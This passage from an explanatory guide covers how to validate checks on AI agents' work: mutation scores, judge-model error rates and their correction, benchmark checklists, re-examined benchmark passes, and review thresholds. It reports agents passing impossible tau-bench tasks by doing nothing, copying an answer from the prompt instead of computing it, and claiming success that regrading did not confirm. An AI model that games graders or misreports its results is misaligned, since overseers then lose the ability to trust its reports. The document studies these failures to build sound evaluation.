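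| Tests | Lines run | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days, expects 4.90 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Also 10 days, expects 0 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Also 30 days, expects 0 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Coverage is complete before any test tries day 30, while the surviving mutant points to the missing test. But a mutation score of 67% doesn't mean a false acceptance rate of 33%, because automatic changes to symbols and numbers may not resemble an agent's errors. (This is why SWE-ABS had a model write plausible wrong variants.)

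Both measures give misleading results when the program already contains the error. If the function wrongly uses `>=`, mutation testing treats the correct version, with `>`, as a mutant. A test that wrongly expects 4.90 on day 30 kills this mutant and raises the score. The tester would have to leave out a test that correctly expects 0, because it fails on the original program and mutation testing starts from tests that pass.

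*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examines whether coverage and mutation scores predict how many real bugs a model's tests detect. Eleven models, some run in two modes, wrote about 101,000 tests for the buggy and repaired versions of 318 Java methods.

When the models saw the repaired code, average branch coverage and the mutation score were both useful for comparing models. Each had a correlation of about 0.86 with bug detection, though with only 13 data points. Among suites written by the same model, the correlations were weak, typically below 0.2 for coverage. The number of tests in a suite hardly mattered. Earlier studies, mostly of tests written by people, had found that both measures lost most of their apparent value when suites of equal size were compared.

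When the models saw the buggy code, coverage no longer predicted bug detection, even between models. In one case, a method should have treated two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same characters, but the buggy version returned false when Java stored them as different types. A model that read this version wrote a test requiring false, and that test covers the faulty line as well as a correct test would.

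An agent that tests its own code is in this second situation whenever the code is wrong. High coverage is then no reason to accept the code, although low coverage still means that part of the code never ran. The study used models from 2025 and a single prompt, so the exact correlations may not apply to newer agents.

### Comparing a judge model with people

The usual way to measure a judge model is to compare its verdicts with human labels. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced EvalGen, an early tool for this, because models that grade outputs have the same weaknesses as the models they grade. A user marks some outputs good or bad, and EvalGen selects the candidate checks that best match those marks.

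With 16 marked outputs per task, the selected checks caught only a third of the bad summaries of medical conversations and rejected 10% of the good ones. On product descriptions, they caught 73% of the bad outputs but rejected 39% of the good ones.

Shankar and colleagues also watched nine practitioners use the tool, and saw that people changed their criteria as they graded, with some going back to change earlier grades. The researchers called this criteria drift, and it complicates the advice to write criteria before seeing any output. A reasonable compromise is to settle the criteria on one batch of outputs, then measure the judge on another batch without changing them.

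People who know the task should agree on how to settle disagreements, then label each output in that second batch without seeing the judge's verdict. The tester then calculates the two error rates separately, because overall agreement can mislead. If 90% of the outputs are right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time. The batch should also include wrong outputs that look finished. Advani found that on AppWorld, where agents leave no closing message, judges treated long, complicated sequences of actions as a sign of success and did little better than chance.

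The two rates also make it possible to correct a judge's overall score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

share truly correct = (share passed − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate).

Suppose a judge accepts 30% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of right ones. An agent that is always wrong would score 30%, and one that is always right would score 90%. If the judge passes 60% of an agent's outputs, the formula gives (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), so only 50% are correct.

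The human labels limit how precise the corrected figure can be. If people labelled 100 right and 100 wrong outputs to estimate the judge's rates, the 50% has a margin of about 9 percentage points either way, even if the judge then scores a million outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten outputs of each kind first, then concentrating on whichever kind contributes more uncertainty, which in this example is the wrong outputs.

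A judge's error rates can also differ from one agent to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges grade biology answers by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it about 12 points behind because they were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 22 or 33 points behind. A method that used separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead.

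Measuring a judge on one agent and reusing the result for the next is therefore risky. Fiedler recommends reporting the error rates for each model with their uncertainty, and making a weaker claim when the judge is poor instead of looking for the correction that gives the best result. No correction formula will help much with a judge that accepts 50% of wrong outputs and rejects 45% of right ones, because its verdict is almost unrelated to whether the output is right.

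### What published guides recommend

The most detailed public advice on grading agents comes from Anthropic's guide and from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Its 25 authors include staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute. The two overlap a good deal:

| | Anthropic | Zhu and colleagues |
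|---|---|---|
| Can the task be done? | Write a reference solution that passes every grader | Verify the expected answers and, ideally, provide an automatic solver |
| Are the tests good? | Make sure two experts would reach the same verdict | Have people check the tests, and measure their quality, for example by coverage |
| Is the judge accurate? | Compare it closely with human experts, and let it answer "Unknown" | Document its accuracy, its consistency and its agreement with people |
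| What about remaining flaws? | Read transcripts regularly and give someone responsibility for upkeep | Publish the flaws with an estimate of their effect |

Neither guide gives an acceptable error rate for a judge. Zhu and colleagues put more weight on evidence that outsiders can inspect, which makes sense for a published benchmark. Anthropic writes for teams improving a product and relies more on people reading what the agent did. Its own experience supports this. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then noticed faults in the test, including that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after the faults were fixed and it was run with less restrictive software around it.

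Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten well-known benchmarks. Seven had tasks that were impossible or allowed shortcuts, and seven had graders that could misjudge the result. In the airline section of τ-bench, 38% of the tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The grader counted them as solved if the database stayed the same, so an agent that did nothing passed them all. KernelBench tested code for graphics chips on random inputs that varied in their numbers but never in their shape, which overstated the share of correct code by 31 percentage points.

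Testing a check with a do-nothing agent is worthwhile because it takes only minutes. An empty report, a payment record with a total of 1 euro and a late-fee function that always returns 0 should all fail. If one passes, the check is inadequate and there is no need to seed 60 faults.

Some advice conflicts. An undated page of Anthropic's developer documentation recommends many automatically graded cases over fewer graded by hand, even if the automatic grades are slightly less reliable. More cases reduce the effect of chance but not a judge's systematic errors, as the margin of 9 points shows. The newer guide sensibly resolves this by recommending human grades as a way to measure the automatic grader's accuracy. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), two Google engineers, write in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* that they often prefer tests of specific behaviours because a benchmark's total score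 can move by several points without anyone knowing why.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) shows the checklist in use. The researchers kept the test data away from the agent, had a separate agent compute the scores with standard code, and compared the findings of the agent that looked for cheating with human judgment.

### Recorded passes examined again

Even a pass from a well-known benchmark may not hold up. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, applied four checks to passes that benchmarks had already recorded:

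- **Regrading.** Does the benchmark's own grader still pass the saved output?
- **Origin of the answer.** Did the values in the answer come from commands the agent ran or files it read, or did the agent simply type them in?
- **Honest report.** Does the agent's claim of success match the regraded result?
- **Stability.** Do five runs of the task all end in the same band (pass, partial or fail)?

They used 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and 66 from Terminal-Bench, with five agents on each. Only 19 of 84 passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks on the first benchmark, and 76 of 180 (42.2%) on the second. Many passes failed more than one check, so the counts overlap:

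| Passes that failed | Agents' Last Exam (84) | Terminal-Bench (180) |
|---|---|---|
| Regrading | 34 | 24 |
| Origin of the answer | 31 | 19 |
| Honest report | 7 | 12 |
| Stability | 20 | 68 |

An unstable agent can still produce a correct output, so the 77% and 58% figures don't show how many passing outputs were wrong. If the correct amount is 245 euros, an agent that enters 245 in three runs out of five and 254 in the others is unstable, but each record with 245 is right. An agent that enters 254 every time is stable and always wrong. On Terminal-Bench, 38% of the passes were unstable, but regrading contradicted only 16 of the 180, or 9%. The other eight regrading failures were tasks that the researchers couldn't regrade without special hardware.

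An agent can also give a correct answer without doing the required work. In one clinical task, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct value but had copied it from the prompt instead of calculating it, as the task required. The pass was therefore poor evidence that the agent could do the next such task. When the researchers repeated the task, the agent passed three times out of five.

Which of these matters depends on what someone is relying on. A person paying one invoice needs to know whether that record is right, while a company choosing an agent for 10,000 invoices also needs to know how often the agent will succeed. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts from the chance that all *k* succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only 42% of the time.

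The four checks have error rates too, so a wrong output can pass all of them. Sediqin and colleagues planted correct answers in runs that had not done the work to reach them. Their tool flagged 36 of 38 runs where the answer had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 where the agent had run code that wrote the answer. The stability figures are also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results varied on 25% of 87 tasks in one round of runs, and on 46% in another round that used 50 of those tasks. Regrading uses the benchmark's own grader, so a wrong output that passes once will usually pass again.

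### When to accept, sample or escalate

The measured rates can now determine whether a passing output needs a person's attention. Let *w* be the chance that a passing output is wrong, *r* the chance that a reviewer would find the error, *L* the cost of an undetected error and *c* the cost of a review. A review is worth its cost if

*w* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

For the suite that missed 18 of 60 faults, the prudent miss rate to use is the upper limit of 43%. If 70% of outputs were correct before the check, about 16% of those that pass could be wrong. A review that costs 10 euros and finds 90% of errors is then worth doing when an error would cost more than about 71 euros. For a suite that missed none of the 60, the upper limit is 5%, so about 2% of passing outputs could be wrong and the threshold rises to about 530 euros. A wrong fee on one invoice may well cost less than either threshold, but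 an error in a function that calculates the fee for every customer would cost more than both.

This leads to a rule in three steps:

1. Escalate the output to someone who can consult the source or decide what the rule should be if nobody has measured the check on this kind of error, if the check returned "unverified", or if repeated runs gave conflicting answers. Do the same before any serious action that can't be undone.
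2. Otherwise, have someone review every passing output if the expected saving is greater than the cost of the review.
3. If it isn't, accept the passing outputs and review a random sample of them.

The sample measures *w* directly, without assuming how many outputs were correct before the check. If a clerk compares 100 accepted records with their invoices and finds 4 errors, about 4% of accepted records are wrong, with a plausible range of 2% to 10%. A smaller sample of rejected outputs shows how much correct work the check rejects.

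If the expected saving at the upper end of the range is more than the cost of a review, the company should go back to reviewing everything until it has improved the check. It should do the same whenever it changes the agent's model.
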